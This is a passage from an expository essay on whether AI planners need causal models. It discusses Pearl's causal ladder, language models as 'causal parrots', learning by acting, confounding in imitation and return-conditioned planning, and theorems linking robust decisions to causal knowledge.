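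Even random exploration is not always enough for plans of several steps. Suppose an agent can see a door but not whether it is locked, and a button in another room unlocks it. After exploring at random, the agent may correctly predict that pushing the door opens it 30% of the time. That prediction is too low once the agent has pressed the button, so its model must use past observations and actions as well as what it currently sees.

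Schulte and Poupart also find that conditional probabilities are not enough to answer questions asked in hindsight. For example, a player who passed and failed to score may wonder whether a shot would have gone in. The failure may be evidence about hidden factors, and using that evidence requires a causal model.

### Whether the condition brings causation back in

Critics reply that "the state includes everything that drives both the action and the outcome" is a claim about causes. The hospital table supported opposite decisions depending on whether severity came before or after the drug, so someone has to know which variables belong in the state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that agents that do well on certain tasks must have learned roughly the right transition function. Nayebi must also assume that choosing an action is an intervention in order to call that function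 interventional.

Papineau discusses a reply from philosophers who want to define causation by correlations alone, as he once did. If a study omits a common cause and reaches the wrong conclusion, adding the missing variable will expose the mistake. They can then define the true causal order as whatever order remains as we add more variables, without first assuming that none are missing.

Papineau now rejects this account, partly because some correlations have no causal explanation. Venice's water levels and London's bread prices are correlated because both have risen since 1800, but neither causes the other and they have no common cause. The definition would also be little help to a planner with a fixed set of records, because the planner cannot tell whether another variable would overturn its conclusions.

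A better evidentialist reply is that the condition has to be true of the agent's situation, but the agent does not have to know this. An agent that explores at random will learn accurate predictions about its actions even if it has no concept of a cause. Its engineers may need causal reasoning to explain why the method works, just as a biologist may need optics to explain how an animal sees.

This answers the objection for an agent that learns from its own exploration. But an agent that learns from records of other people's choices has to decide whether their results apply to its own choices. An evidentialist would say the agent should condition on everything it knows, including its reasons for acting. But if the records leave out other people's reasons, they don't show how often each outcome followed when people acted for the agent's reasons, and the agent has to judge how its choice differs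 from theirs.

*Egan and Agents* proposes that where evidential decision theory would mislead an agent, the agent should assign the state the same probability under every act. To apply this rule, the agent has to know which states its acts cannot affect. This looks like causal knowledge, though an evidentialist could call it more conditional probabilities. Either way, an agent that judges this correctly for all its available actions can make correct interventional predictions. It is still disputed whether the agent also needs a causal model to make those judgements correctly, especially for actions nobody has tried.

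Evidentialists and causalists also disagree about what counts as a good choice. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that it would also take a visible $1,000. A simple evidentialist takes only the closed box, because doing so is good evidence that the money is there. A causalist takes the $1,000 as well, because the choice cannot change what is in the box. Under Eells's defence, the evidentialist would also take both.

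Few planners will face such a predictor, and the source of the data matters more for most planners. Random exploration guarantees accurate single-step predictions, but it is too slow, expensive or dangerous for many actions. A system trained on text or video does not choose the actions it learns from.

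## Whether causal knowledge can be read or must be gained by acting

People who agree that a planner needs interventional predictions still disagree about where it can get them. Some think reading is enough, because text is full of reports by people who intervened and wrote down what happened. Others think a system has to act and see the results, because a system that has only read can repeat other people's causal claims but cannot check them or add to them.

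### What predicting text requires

If a journal published a randomised trial of the drug in the hospital example, a system trained on the text would need to predict a figure near 72.5% after the words "of the patients we assigned to the drug, the share who recovered was". That figure is P(recovery | do(drug)). If the sentence were about patients whose doctors chose the drug for them, the right figure would be 59%. To predict both sentences well, the system has to learn which wording goes with an interventional probability and which with an observational one.

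Text can help even when it reports no experiment. A medical textbook could often settle whether Z came before or after the treatment, which the numbers in the hospital table could not. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) proposed using language models to give human analysts causal graphs and background knowledge. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could usually identify which of two named variables causes the other, and did better than the algorithms then available. The models worked only from the variables' names, so Kıcıman and colleagues suggested pairing them with statistical methods that use the measurements. They also found that the models failed in unpredictable ways.

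### What Pearl took back in 2023

In 2018, Pearl thought learning machines were stuck on the first rung of the ladder. After trying ChatGPT, he told Dana Mackenzie, co-author of his popular book on causation, that it had forced him to reconsider. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), he says the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and text may contain information from the two higher rungs. He had not considered that a program could cite causal information from its training text without seeing any of the underlying data.

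Pearl withdrew a prediction about machines, but his later interviews show that he still accepts the causal hierarchy theorem. In The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, he says that language models do not violate the ladder's restrictions, because their input already includes higher-rung information. When a model reads about smoking and cancer, it gets doctors' interpretations of what they saw in patients. The theorem concerns a learner that has only observations and no causal assumptions, which does not describe a language model.

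Pearl also kept most of his doubts. In the spring of 2024, the host of the Causal Bandits Podcast raised Lampinen and colleagues' point that passive data can record interventions, in the episode *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*. Pearl replied that language models copy the causal models of the people who wrote the text, and that this is different from learning a causal model from data. He called the result a "salad of rumors" and said he did not know how the mixture worked. He told The Peterman Post that he did not expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence, and he took the same view in January 2026 on Sam Harris's podcast Making Sense, in the episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*.

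Pearl proposes testing a system by giving it raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, letting it run some experiments, and seeing what it can find out without articles from the internet. He thinks a language model would fail, whereas a baby in a crib works out which toys make a noise without reading anything. The test is harsh, because human scientists would also struggle without everything they had read, and Pearl told Mackenzie that people learn a lot of causal information from books. So a system could fail and still understand something about causes. A pass would be more informative, because it would show that the system can find causes nobody has described to it.

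### Tiehen's argument about causal words

The philosopher Justin Tiehen examined the same change from the other direction. His target was Pearl's "mini-Turing test", in which a machine hears a simple story and must answer causal questions about it as well as a three-year-old could. In Pearl's favourite story, a court orders an execution, a captain signals, and two obedient riflemen fire. Either shot would be enough to kill the prisoner. The machine must work out that if one rifleman had held his fire, the prisoner would still have died, because the other would have shot him.

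According to Tiehen in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, Pearl's prediction that deep learning would fail rests on the causal hierarchy theorem. Tiehen calls this an argument from underdetermination.

Tiehen replies that although causal properties may be unobservable, causal words such as "cause" are as visible in a training text as the word "red". Let x mean that a text describes a firing squad, and y that it contains a certain counterfactual sentence. Then P(y | x) is an ordinary conditional probability that a system confined to the first rung can estimate. The argument from underdetermination therefore gives no reason to think that such a system cannot predict the right answers.

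Tiehen concludes that language models should pass the test eventually, but he counts this against the test. He argues that a system could pass without grasping interventions or counterfactuals, because it would depend entirely on people who can act and imagine things and then write about them. He calls this the mini-Lovelace reply, after Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's planned computer had no pretensions to originate anything.

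A planner can often use causal knowledge that someone else discovered. A canal builder who has read that oil on the swamps stops malaria can plan as well as the person who discovered it. Relying on what others have written becomes a problem when nobody has written about the action in question, or when what they wrote is wrong. Text data determine how often people write that Y follows from doing X, which can differ from how often it does. Tiehen's argument removes the gap between seeing and doing for text, but not the gap between what people write and what is true.

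### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) accept in *Causal Parrots* that language models can give correct causal answers, but they give the models little credit for this. Their explanation starts with a "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem, which is that observational data may consist of sentences that state the causal assumptions a learner needs.

Their example is a real correlation of 0.79 between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel laureates it has per head. Chocolate presumably does not produce laureates, and a likely common cause is wealth. In a simplified version, a country is rich with probability ½. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate with probability ½ and, independently, has many laureates with probability ½. A poor country has neither. So a quarter of all countries have many laureates, but among countries that eat a lot of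 chocolate the share is a half:

P(many laureates | much chocolate) = ½

P(many laureates | do(much chocolate)) = P(many laureates) = ¼

Someone with only the figures for chocolate and laureates could not tell that the second line is right. Suppose we add a second model with a single variable W, whose value is the causal graph of the chocolate model. We can think of W as an encyclopedia entry. Observing W shows that wealth has arrows to both chocolate and laureates and that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates. Anyone who has read the entry and knows that a quarter of countries have many laureates can work out that the intervention leaves the share at ¼. Zečević and colleagues call the second model a meta-model of the first, because observing it is enough to answer interventional questions about the first.

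Zečević and colleagues then apply this to text. The sentence "altitude lowers temperature" and the question "does altitude affect temperature?" turn up in similar places because both come from the same physical fact. Rewriting one would not change the other, so they are correlated but neither causes the other. A language model learns the correlation and answers yes. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models get causal questions right only when the training text contained the fact and repeating it was the best prediction. Such a model knows that altitude affects temperature as a person who looked it up does, but it lacks the understanding of someone who worked it out from measurements.

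The conjecture is hard to test. To prove it, researchers would have to identify the meta-models behind the training text, show that the stated facts are the answers that minimise training error, and show that language models give those answers. Zečević and colleagues consider the first two steps infeasible or nearly so, and tested only the third, with mixed results. In one experiment, they took thousands of cause-and-effect pairs from a public database, converted them into the numerical codes that a GPT-3 model gives to sentences, and judged each new pair by the closest stored sentence. The method correctly linked smoking to cancer, a pair that was in the database, but was unreliable where they could not find a related fact. A method that looks up the nearest stored sentence is almost bound to produce this pattern, so the result is little evidence of how a language model answers direct questions.

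Their definition of a meta-model is also broader than the word "parrot" suggests. It requires only that one can answer interventional questions about one model by observing another. A library that contained no facts about chocolate, but did contain an explanation of how to recognise a confounder and the income of every country, could also meet this requirement. Its reader would have to work out the answer instead of reciting it. In the paper, being causal about a question means giving the right interventional answer, wherever that answer came from. By that standard, language models are causal about some questions, and the dispute is over how far their answers extend beyond the stated facts.

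### The case for learning by acting

David Silver, known for game-playing programs at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want AI to rely much less on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that an agent that imitates human reasoning inherits human mistakes. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments and changing their principles to fit the results. Silver and Sutton warn that an agent that cannot do this becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

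They propose that an agent build a world model that predicts the consequences of its own actions. A health assistant, for example, might predict how a user's heart rate and sleep would change if it recommended a gym rather than a podcast, then correct the model based on what happened. The reward would also come from the user's results, rather than from an expert who judges the advice before anyone has tried it. In mathematics, they point to AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

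The historical examples are good evidence that somebody has to experiment, but weaker evidence that each learner has to. Most physicists learned quantum mechanics by reading about other people's experiments, and the physicists who went beyond Newton had read his work first. Silver and Sutton also note that experience and human data are not exact opposites, because a dog learns entirely from experience but people are part of that experience.

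Their argument is stronger for facts too local for anyone to have written down. No book describes how one particular user will respond to a gym recommendation. A coding agent also won't find in its training text which services in a private company depend on the constraint its migration would remove, so it has to inspect the system or try the change somewhere safe.

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who has left Meta for a company that develops world models, bases his case on planning. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, he distinguishes two kinds of world model. An unconditional model predicts the next state of the world from the present one. A conditional model, which LeCun calls causal, also takes in an action the agent is considering. A planner can use a conditional model to search for a sequence of actions that leads to a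 specified state, even in situations it has never encountered. LeCun thinks a pure language model cannot do this because it produces one word after another without searching for a good outcome. He accepts that some systems add a search over many candidate answers, but he considers this a primitive version of planning and no longer calls those systems pure language models.

LeCun uses a baby in a high chair to illustrate how a learner gets such a model. At around eight months, babies throw their toys on the floor and watch them fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't fall. He thinks an agent should likewise try the actions whose results it is least sure of and correct its model when the model is wrong. But he does not think acting is always necessary. Astronomers cannot move the planets, yet they have built models he describes as "kind of causal" by finding a good way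 to represent what they observe.

LeCun calls every conditional model causal. This is fair for the baby, who learned how toys fall by throwing them. But a model that learned from recordings of other people's actions may be missing a factor that affected both the actions and their outcomes, as the hockey coach's data left out the player's health.

Acting also has limits as a source of causal knowledge. Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning gets a system to "level one and three-fourths". He says a program that has played many games of chess can tell which of two familiar moves is better, but can infer nothing about a third move it has never tried, or about the combined effect of two interventions it has tried separately. This is true of a learner that only stores how well each move turned out, but one with a world model can simulate the untried move. LeCun, Silver and Sutton want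 learners that do this. The simulation may still be wrong, and Pearl would say that only a causal model gives a good reason to trust it.

### Facts, methods and updating

An agent might learn three things from text: particular causal facts, a general method for finding causes, and the ability to update on its own results. The arguments above do not apply equally to all three.

Everyone discussed here accepts that text supplies facts. Zečević and colleagues imply this when they call language models parrots, as does Pearl when he speaks of rumours. A planner that relies on these facts will lack facts about actions that nobody has tried or written about, and it will repeat the common errors of its sources.

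A general method for finding causes is more valuable than a collection of known causal facts because it can produce facts that nobody has written down. Text explains randomised trials and contains records of people changing one component at a time until a machine worked. In Causal Bandits Podcast, Pearl describes another method using the example of malaria, which people once blamed on bad air from swamps. An investigator can ask what comes between visiting a swamp and falling ill, then intervene on each candidate. A mask should help if the cause is the air, and a net should help if it is mosquitoes. A system could learn to recite this advice without being able to follow it. But working out what the last test ruled out helps to predict the next line of a debugging log, so training on text somewhat favours learning the method itself. The causal parrots argument does not rule this out, and Lampinen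 and colleagues ran experiments to test whether it happens.

To update on results, an agent must find out how its latest action turned out. It cannot learn this from existing text, so Silver and Sutton are right that it needs experience. But reading could still give it the ability to learn from that experience. Silver and Sutton count an agent as learning from experience if it adapts by any means, including by using new feedback within a task while its network stays the same. An agent trained only on text meets that description if it reads an error message and changes its plan.

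Many systems already learn from both reading and acting. Silver and Sutton observe that language models that write code have improved by running it and learning from the results. What a system can learn from reading alone still matters for actions that are too dangerous or expensive to try, and for judging what the system might be able to plan before anyone lets it act.

### What evidence would count

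Correct answers to familiar questions, such as whether smoking causes cancer, do not help to decide between the views, since a model could produce them by reciting or by reasoning. New test questions are not enough either. Kıcıman and colleagues found that language models still did well on datasets created after their training ended, which shows that the models had not simply memorised the test, but a new dataset can still contain facts that were in the training data. Zečević and colleagues make a related complaint about a popular set of cause-and-effect pairs, one of which is altitude and temperature. They also suspected, but could not prove, that GPT-4 did well on some of their own questions because an earlier version of their paper, containing many of those questions, was online before GPT-4 was trained.

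A better test uses an invented system whose parts and connections appear in no text. If a model that has only read can choose informative experiments on that system, work out its structure and predict the results of new actions, then it has learned a method from reading. If the recitation view is right, the model will do badly there, its accuracy elsewhere will depend on how often its training text states the fact, and it will repeat popular mistakes. A moderate drop in accuracy on unfamiliar material would be weak evidence either way. The host of Causal Bandits Podcast told Pearl that language models did far worse with bare variables than with everyday objects, but added that people are similar.

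Researchers could test whether acting itself matters by comparing two learners that receive identical data. One chooses its own actions in a new environment, and the other only reads the complete record of those actions and their results. If both then plan equally well, acting helped only by producing data, which someone else could have collected. If the learner that acted plans better, it gained something that the record did not provide.

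## When predictions learned from someone else's actions mislead a planner

A planner often has to work from a record of what other people did. Those who think planning needs causal knowledge and those who think conditional prediction is enough disagree about how often such a record will mislead the planner.

### The prize-or-frog problem

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two closed boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from many recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

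Let Θ be the box with the prize, A the box opened and O its contents. The model forecasts the expert as well as anyone could. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. After the expert opens box 1, the probability of a prize is

P(O = prize | A = 1) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, A = 1) P(θ | A = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

This is correct, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is.

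Suppose the model now has to choose a box itself. It has no access to Θ, so it picks at random, say box 1. If it conditions on this choice as it did on the expert's, it assigns P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = 1 and predicts the prize with certainty, as it would have after picking box 2. The correct probability of finding the prize is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion, because the model uses its own action as evidence about the world. More recordings would not correct the error, since the expert finds the prize in every one.

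The do-operator does correct it. The expert's knowledge influenced the expert's choice, so the graph has an arrow from Θ to A. When the model chooses, that arrow disappears, and the choice carries no information about Θ:

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, A = 1) P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

This is the back-door formula from the hospital example, with the location of the prize in place of severity.

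Someone has to know whether the prize's location determines the expert's choice or the choice determines the location. Suppose a stagehand waits for the expert to choose a box and then slips the prize into it. The recordings would look the same, but the prize would now follow the choice, so the correct probability that the prize is in the box the model itself chooses would be 1. Ortega and colleagues make the same point by reversing the causal arrow in their graph, and conclude that imitating an expert requires knowing the reasons behind the expert's actions.

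### Losing money and growing more confident

Ortega and colleagues used five slot machines to test whether the results of repeated choices correct the model. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best but is a little careless, playing it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model of this expert then plays for twenty rounds without knowing which machine is best.

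Suppose the model picks machine 3 at random and wins nothing. A bad machine is three times as likely as the best one to pay nothing, so the probability that machine 3 is best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But if the model counts its own choice as the expert's, it also treats that choice as evidence for machine 3, because the expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best. The choice multiplies the odds by six and the loss divides them by three, so every losing play doubles the odds that the machine played is the best. After this first loss, the probability for machine 3 rises to 33%.

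Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of each method. When the model treated its past choices as evidence, it settled on the best machine in one run and on poor machines in the other two. When it treated them as interventions, it explored more, and in all three runs it played the best machine almost every time in the last five rounds. Six runs only illustrate the difference, but the arithmetic shows why seeing the results of its choices may not be enough for a model to find the best machine.

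### Asking what a winner would have done

Some planners choose actions by starting from a desired result. The Decision Transformer, a well-known example from 2021, learns to predict each recorded action from the situation and the total reward that followed. To use it, an engineer specifies a high reward and the system takes the action it predicts.

In the prize-or-frog problem, conditioning the model on getting the prize does not help. Every recording ends with the prize, so the model still picks either box with probability 1/2 and predicts success. Ortega and colleagues explain that choosing a goal is itself an action, so conditioning on the goal gives the model false information about the hidden state.

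Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that the method can fail even without a knowledgeable expert. In their simplest test, an agent has three actions, and the recorded agent chose among them at random. One action always pays 1. Another, a gamble, pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. Among the recorded cases that ended with a reward of exactly 1, which exclude the gambles that lost, two thirds came from the safe action and one third from the gamble. A system conditioned on a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and earns 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17 on average.

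They also proved that, with unlimited data, a learner that plans this way can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that the goal was reached would not change the predicted results of the actions along the way. A chess position reached by one's own moves alone would qualify, but a lottery win would not. Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the recorded games into groups that carry no information about luck, and then has the learner aim for a high average reward within a group.

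In a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, the return-conditioned system won 57% of games, an established method that estimates the value of each action won 70%, and ESPER won 81%. Training the return-conditioned system on all five million frames instead of 5% of them made no difference to its performance.

These results are not evidence against conditional prediction in general. In the gambling test, the recorded actions were random, so the conditional probability of each reward given each action was also the interventional probability. The system went wrong because it predicted which action usually came before a reward of 1, rather than what reward each action would bring. The value-based method predicted the reward for each action from the same data and earned the maximum.

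Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, found a related problem with plans that need several good moves in a row. In their card game, a player chooses a heart or a diamond three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. In a record of random players, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to win. A model asked to play like a winner therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. It would always follow a first diamond with two more, but it chooses its first move as if its later moves would be random.

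Douglas and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining such a model on its own successful games leads it to an optimal policy. In the card game, the chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1.

### Leaving out what the actor saw

Data from an agent's own past actions can also mislead it if its world model leaves out something that influenced those actions. In *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) studied partial models, which predict the results of a series of actions without predicting everything the agent would see along the way. Engineers use them because predicting every future image takes a lot of computation. MuZero, the game-playing program that Carlsmith counts as a planner, has a model of this kind.

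In their example, an agent that enters a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away. If the agent hugs whatever it meets, its average reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. But suppose that in the past it hugged nine in ten teddies and one in ten grizzlies. Then 90% of its recorded hugs were of teddies, and the average reward for a hug was 0.85. A partial model that predicts reward from "enter the forest, then hug" will learn to predict 0.85.

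This matters if the agent can also stay at home and earn 0.6. Its best strategy in the forest, looking first and then hugging or running, earns only 0.5, so it should stay at home, but the partial model sends it into the forest. Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for the forest and found that the better the recorded policy was, the more the partial model overestimated what a planner could achieve. They note that a medical model could similarly learn that leaving hospital makes people healthier.

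Their repair relies on engineers being able to inspect everything inside an agent. The agent usually does what it intends but sometimes acts at random to explore. If the model also predicts the intended action, it can learn from the times when the agent meant to run from a grizzly but hugged it by accident. The model then correctly values the forest at 0.5.

The correction also worked with learned models. In a version of Pac-Man, planning with the uncorrected model earned visibly less than planning with the corrected one. In a 3D maze where food appeared at random on the left or right, the corrected model predicted food about half the time, as it should have, while the uncorrected model predicted it too often.

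Schulte and Poupart argued that an agent learning from its own actions can avoid hidden confounding because it knows what caused those actions. The forest example shows that the world model must have this information too. More generally, Rezende and colleagues showed that anything about the environment that the policy used but the model lacks is a confounder for the model.

### Imitating an expert for the wrong reasons

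Giving an imitator more information can also make it fail. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by behavioural cloning, which means learning to predict a human driver's actions from camera images. If the images include the dashboard, the network can learn to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on. This rule predicts the driver's braking very well, because the light stays on while the driver brakes. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network may never brake for a pedestrian.

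De Haan and colleagues trained identical networks to imitate an expert on five control tasks, including the video game Pong. In one version of each task, the network was also given the expert's previous action, for example as a small number on the screen. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never performed as well. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

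De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Dequan Wang and colleagues used a realistic driving simulator to compare networks with and without information about the car's past path.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the driver (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions needed | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

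The network with history predicted the driver's actions more accurately than the network without it, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. This supports the claim that better prediction does not always lead to better action.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to imitate the expert using any subset of the inputs, and then ran it in the environment with different subsets. On the two simplest tasks, they identified the correct inputs from the rewards within tens of attempts.

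The problem has persisted beyond the small networks of 2019. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studied imitators that learn to repeat the previous action. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee with the cup always next to a bowl, and so finds the cup by looking for the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human demonstrators looked to direct the imitator to the right parts of the image. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), general-purpose robot policies sometimes tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. It describes causal confusion as a continuing hazard that has needed a separate fix in each case, apart from the burdensome option of asking the expert for advice while the robot acts.

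Researchers disagree about whether the cause is confounding. Some blame the change in conditions when the imitator takes over, and their explanation fits the brake-light case. The human driver and the network both saw the pedestrian, so the driver had no information that the network lacked. But the recorded driving contains few moments when the pedestrian and the brake light suggest different actions. The network's own driving produces many such moments, and it has had little chance to learn what to do in them.

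### Language models that learn from better-informed writers

People write with knowledge that their text does not reveal, so a language model that continues its own text may make the same mistake as the model in the prize-or-frog problem. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model without enough information to identify a paper's author guesses "Maxwell". Writers in its training text who named Maxwell usually had a reason to, so the model then predicts text as if Maxwell were the author.

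Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models' own mistakes affect their later answers. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. They then planted wrong totals in the record of the model's earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth turn, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. A history full of wrong answers is evidence of a careless author, so it is reasonable to predict that the text will continue with more wrong answers.

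Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text. Or the models may work out each turn afresh because they no longer see their earlier reasoning. Removing the history also helped the other models, which fits the second explanation.

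Training a model on the work of a better-informed writer can do lasting harm. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write 800 correct solutions to mathematics problems unaided, and another 800 with a full solution in view. They trained one copy of the model on each set. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model scored 54.8%, the copy trained on unaided solutions scored 51.0%, and the copy trained on informed solutions scored 20.2%.

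The informed solutions were about a sixth as long as the unaided ones and rarely contained words such as "wait" or "maybe". A writer who can see the answer doesn't need to check for mistakes or try another approach. The copy learned to write with the same confidence even though it couldn't see the answer.

However, hidden knowledge may not explain the whole drop. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which the writer never saw the answer. The researchers told two models to solve problems without expressing doubt, then trained them on the solutions that were correct. Their AIME scores fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3%. These are drops of only two and four questions out of thirty, but they suggest that some of the harm in Kim and colleagues' experiment came from losing the habit of checking,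 whatever caused that loss.

### What decides a case

A planner that uses a record of someone else's actions to predict the results of its own can be misled if the recorded actor knew something that the planner cannot see and that influenced both the action and the result. Observational and interventional predictions can then differ by any amount. If the actor had no such hidden knowledge and the record includes enough cases of each action, the two predictions agree, by the full-observation proof given earlier.

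Whether predictions learned from someone else's actions mislead a planner depends on the planner as well as the record of those actions. If a log of poker games shows only the bets, large bets will look better than they are, because players tend to bet more on good hands. A planner that can also see the cards each player held won't be misled in this way.

Often the planner can work out what the actor knew. Ortega and colleagues accept that in many domains the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden factor, so the error is small. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) draws the same lesson from robotics. In one project, a driving program that knew the exact position of everything on the road taught a second program that had only a camera. This worked because the camera image showed most of what the first program knew. In another, a robot learned to estimate its teacher's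 extra information from its own recent experience. When the student could not recover the information, imitation produced poor policies.

*PAST* (2026) proves that learning from a perfect teacher can fail to improve a student at all. In its example, the student has to write a string of all zeros or all ones. The teacher sees a hidden digit, repeats it throughout and always succeeds. At every step the student finds both digits equally likely, so its best imitation of the teacher is to guess each digit. For a ten-digit string, it succeeds about once in 500 attempts.

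A partial clue may not help the planner choose. In the two-box example, the planner might get a hint that is right 90% of the time. It should then open the hinted box, which has a 0.9 probability of containing the prize, compared with 0.1 for the other box. But the record gives a probability of 1 for both. That is only slightly too high for the hinted box but far too high for the other, which the expert opened only when the hint was wrong. A planner that compares the two predictions therefore has no reason to follow the hint. A system that copies the expert opens the hinted box 90% of the time and finds the prize in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of attempts.

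A good clue therefore makes predictions accurate for the actions the expert usually took in that situation, but can leave large errors for other actions. These errors matter more for a planner than for an imitator, because a planner looks for the action with the best predicted result and may choose one that the expert rarely took and whose recorded results are misleading.

### Correcting the error by acting

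A planner can correct these errors by acting and learning from the results. If the model in the prize-or-frog problem opens many boxes itself, it will find a frog about half the time. After it retrains on these records, the ordinary conditional probability it learns will be the correct one, 1/2, just as it would be correct with data from any random exploration.

Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that had fifteen switches. The correct settings of ten switches were the same in every game, and those of the other five changed. The recorded experts knew the whole code. A small model trained on their games learned the ten fixed settings, but also learned to expect the lock to open after one attempt at the other five. It scored 1.39 on a measure of this false confidence, and 0.18 after further training on its own attempts, labelled with whether the lock had opened.

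The further training only raised the share of games in which the model opened the lock from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the model had no way to get the last five settings in advance. A model trained only on random play opened the lock in 0.05% of games. So the experts' record was still very useful, and a fairly short period of acting removed most of the false confidence it had caused. Developers train many language models in a similar sequence, first on human text and then on the results of the models' own outputs.

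Ortega and colleagues propose another method for cases where an expert is available during training. The learner predicts what the expert would do, then acts, and the expert says what the right action would have been. The learner trains on this advice, but its own action determines what happens next, so it learns not to treat its past actions as evidence of hidden knowledge.

Neither method works if the learner has only recordings. When it chooses a different action from the expert's, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Another recording may begin with the action the learner chose, but the hidden factors may have been different there. Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem in 2021 and thought any solution would need assumptions about what the hidden factors might be.

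Checking a single action before taking it can also prevent some mistakes. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that language-model agents that imagine the results of their actions can be too optimistic and may attempt actions that are not currently possible. It recommends using the environment or a stronger model to check whether an action is possible. This would stop a household robot from trying to take a cup out of a closed cupboard, but it would not help in the prize-or-frog problem, because the model can open either box.

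## What an agent must know to cope with a changed environment

A planner can also fail because its environment changes after training. A hospital may start to receive sicker patients, or a city may close a road, and a policy that used to work well stops working. Pearl argued that a system needs a causal model to cope with such changes. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, whatever its design and training.

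### Decisions, utilities and shifts

Richens and Everitt describe a decision task by a causal graph with one decision D, one utility U, and any number of chance variables, which make up the environment. Arrows into D show what the agent sees before it chooses, and arrows into U show what the utility depends on. The chance variables must include every common cause of any two of them, but the agent may see only a few chance variables, or none.

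One example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and then moves to a new ward, where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot first try random decisions on the new patients to see what happens.

In the theorem, such a change, or distributional shift, is an intervention on the chance variables. A local intervention is a simple kind that replaces each value of a variable with another by a fixed rule that ignores other variables. The rule might hold a lamp on, reverse it, or move an object ten centimetres to the left. A reversed lamp still depends on its causes, so a local intervention does not always cut the arrows into a variable as do(X = x) does. A mixture chooses between several local interventions at random, with set probabilities. For example, holding a lamp on or off with equal probability turns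 a lamp that is always on into one that is on half the time, which no single local intervention can do.

Richens and Everitt chose local interventions because they make sense whatever the causal graph is. By contrast, a change that made Y depend on X would create a loop if Y already caused X, so describing such a change requires some knowledge of the graph.

The agent's regret is measured separately in each changed environment, against the best policy for that environment.

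### The three theorems

The first theorem concerns an agent that responds optimally to every mixture of local interventions. For almost all decision tasks, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, directly or indirectly. Someone who knew the variables, the utility function and the agent's policy for each mixture could work out both the graph and the probabilities without observing the environment.

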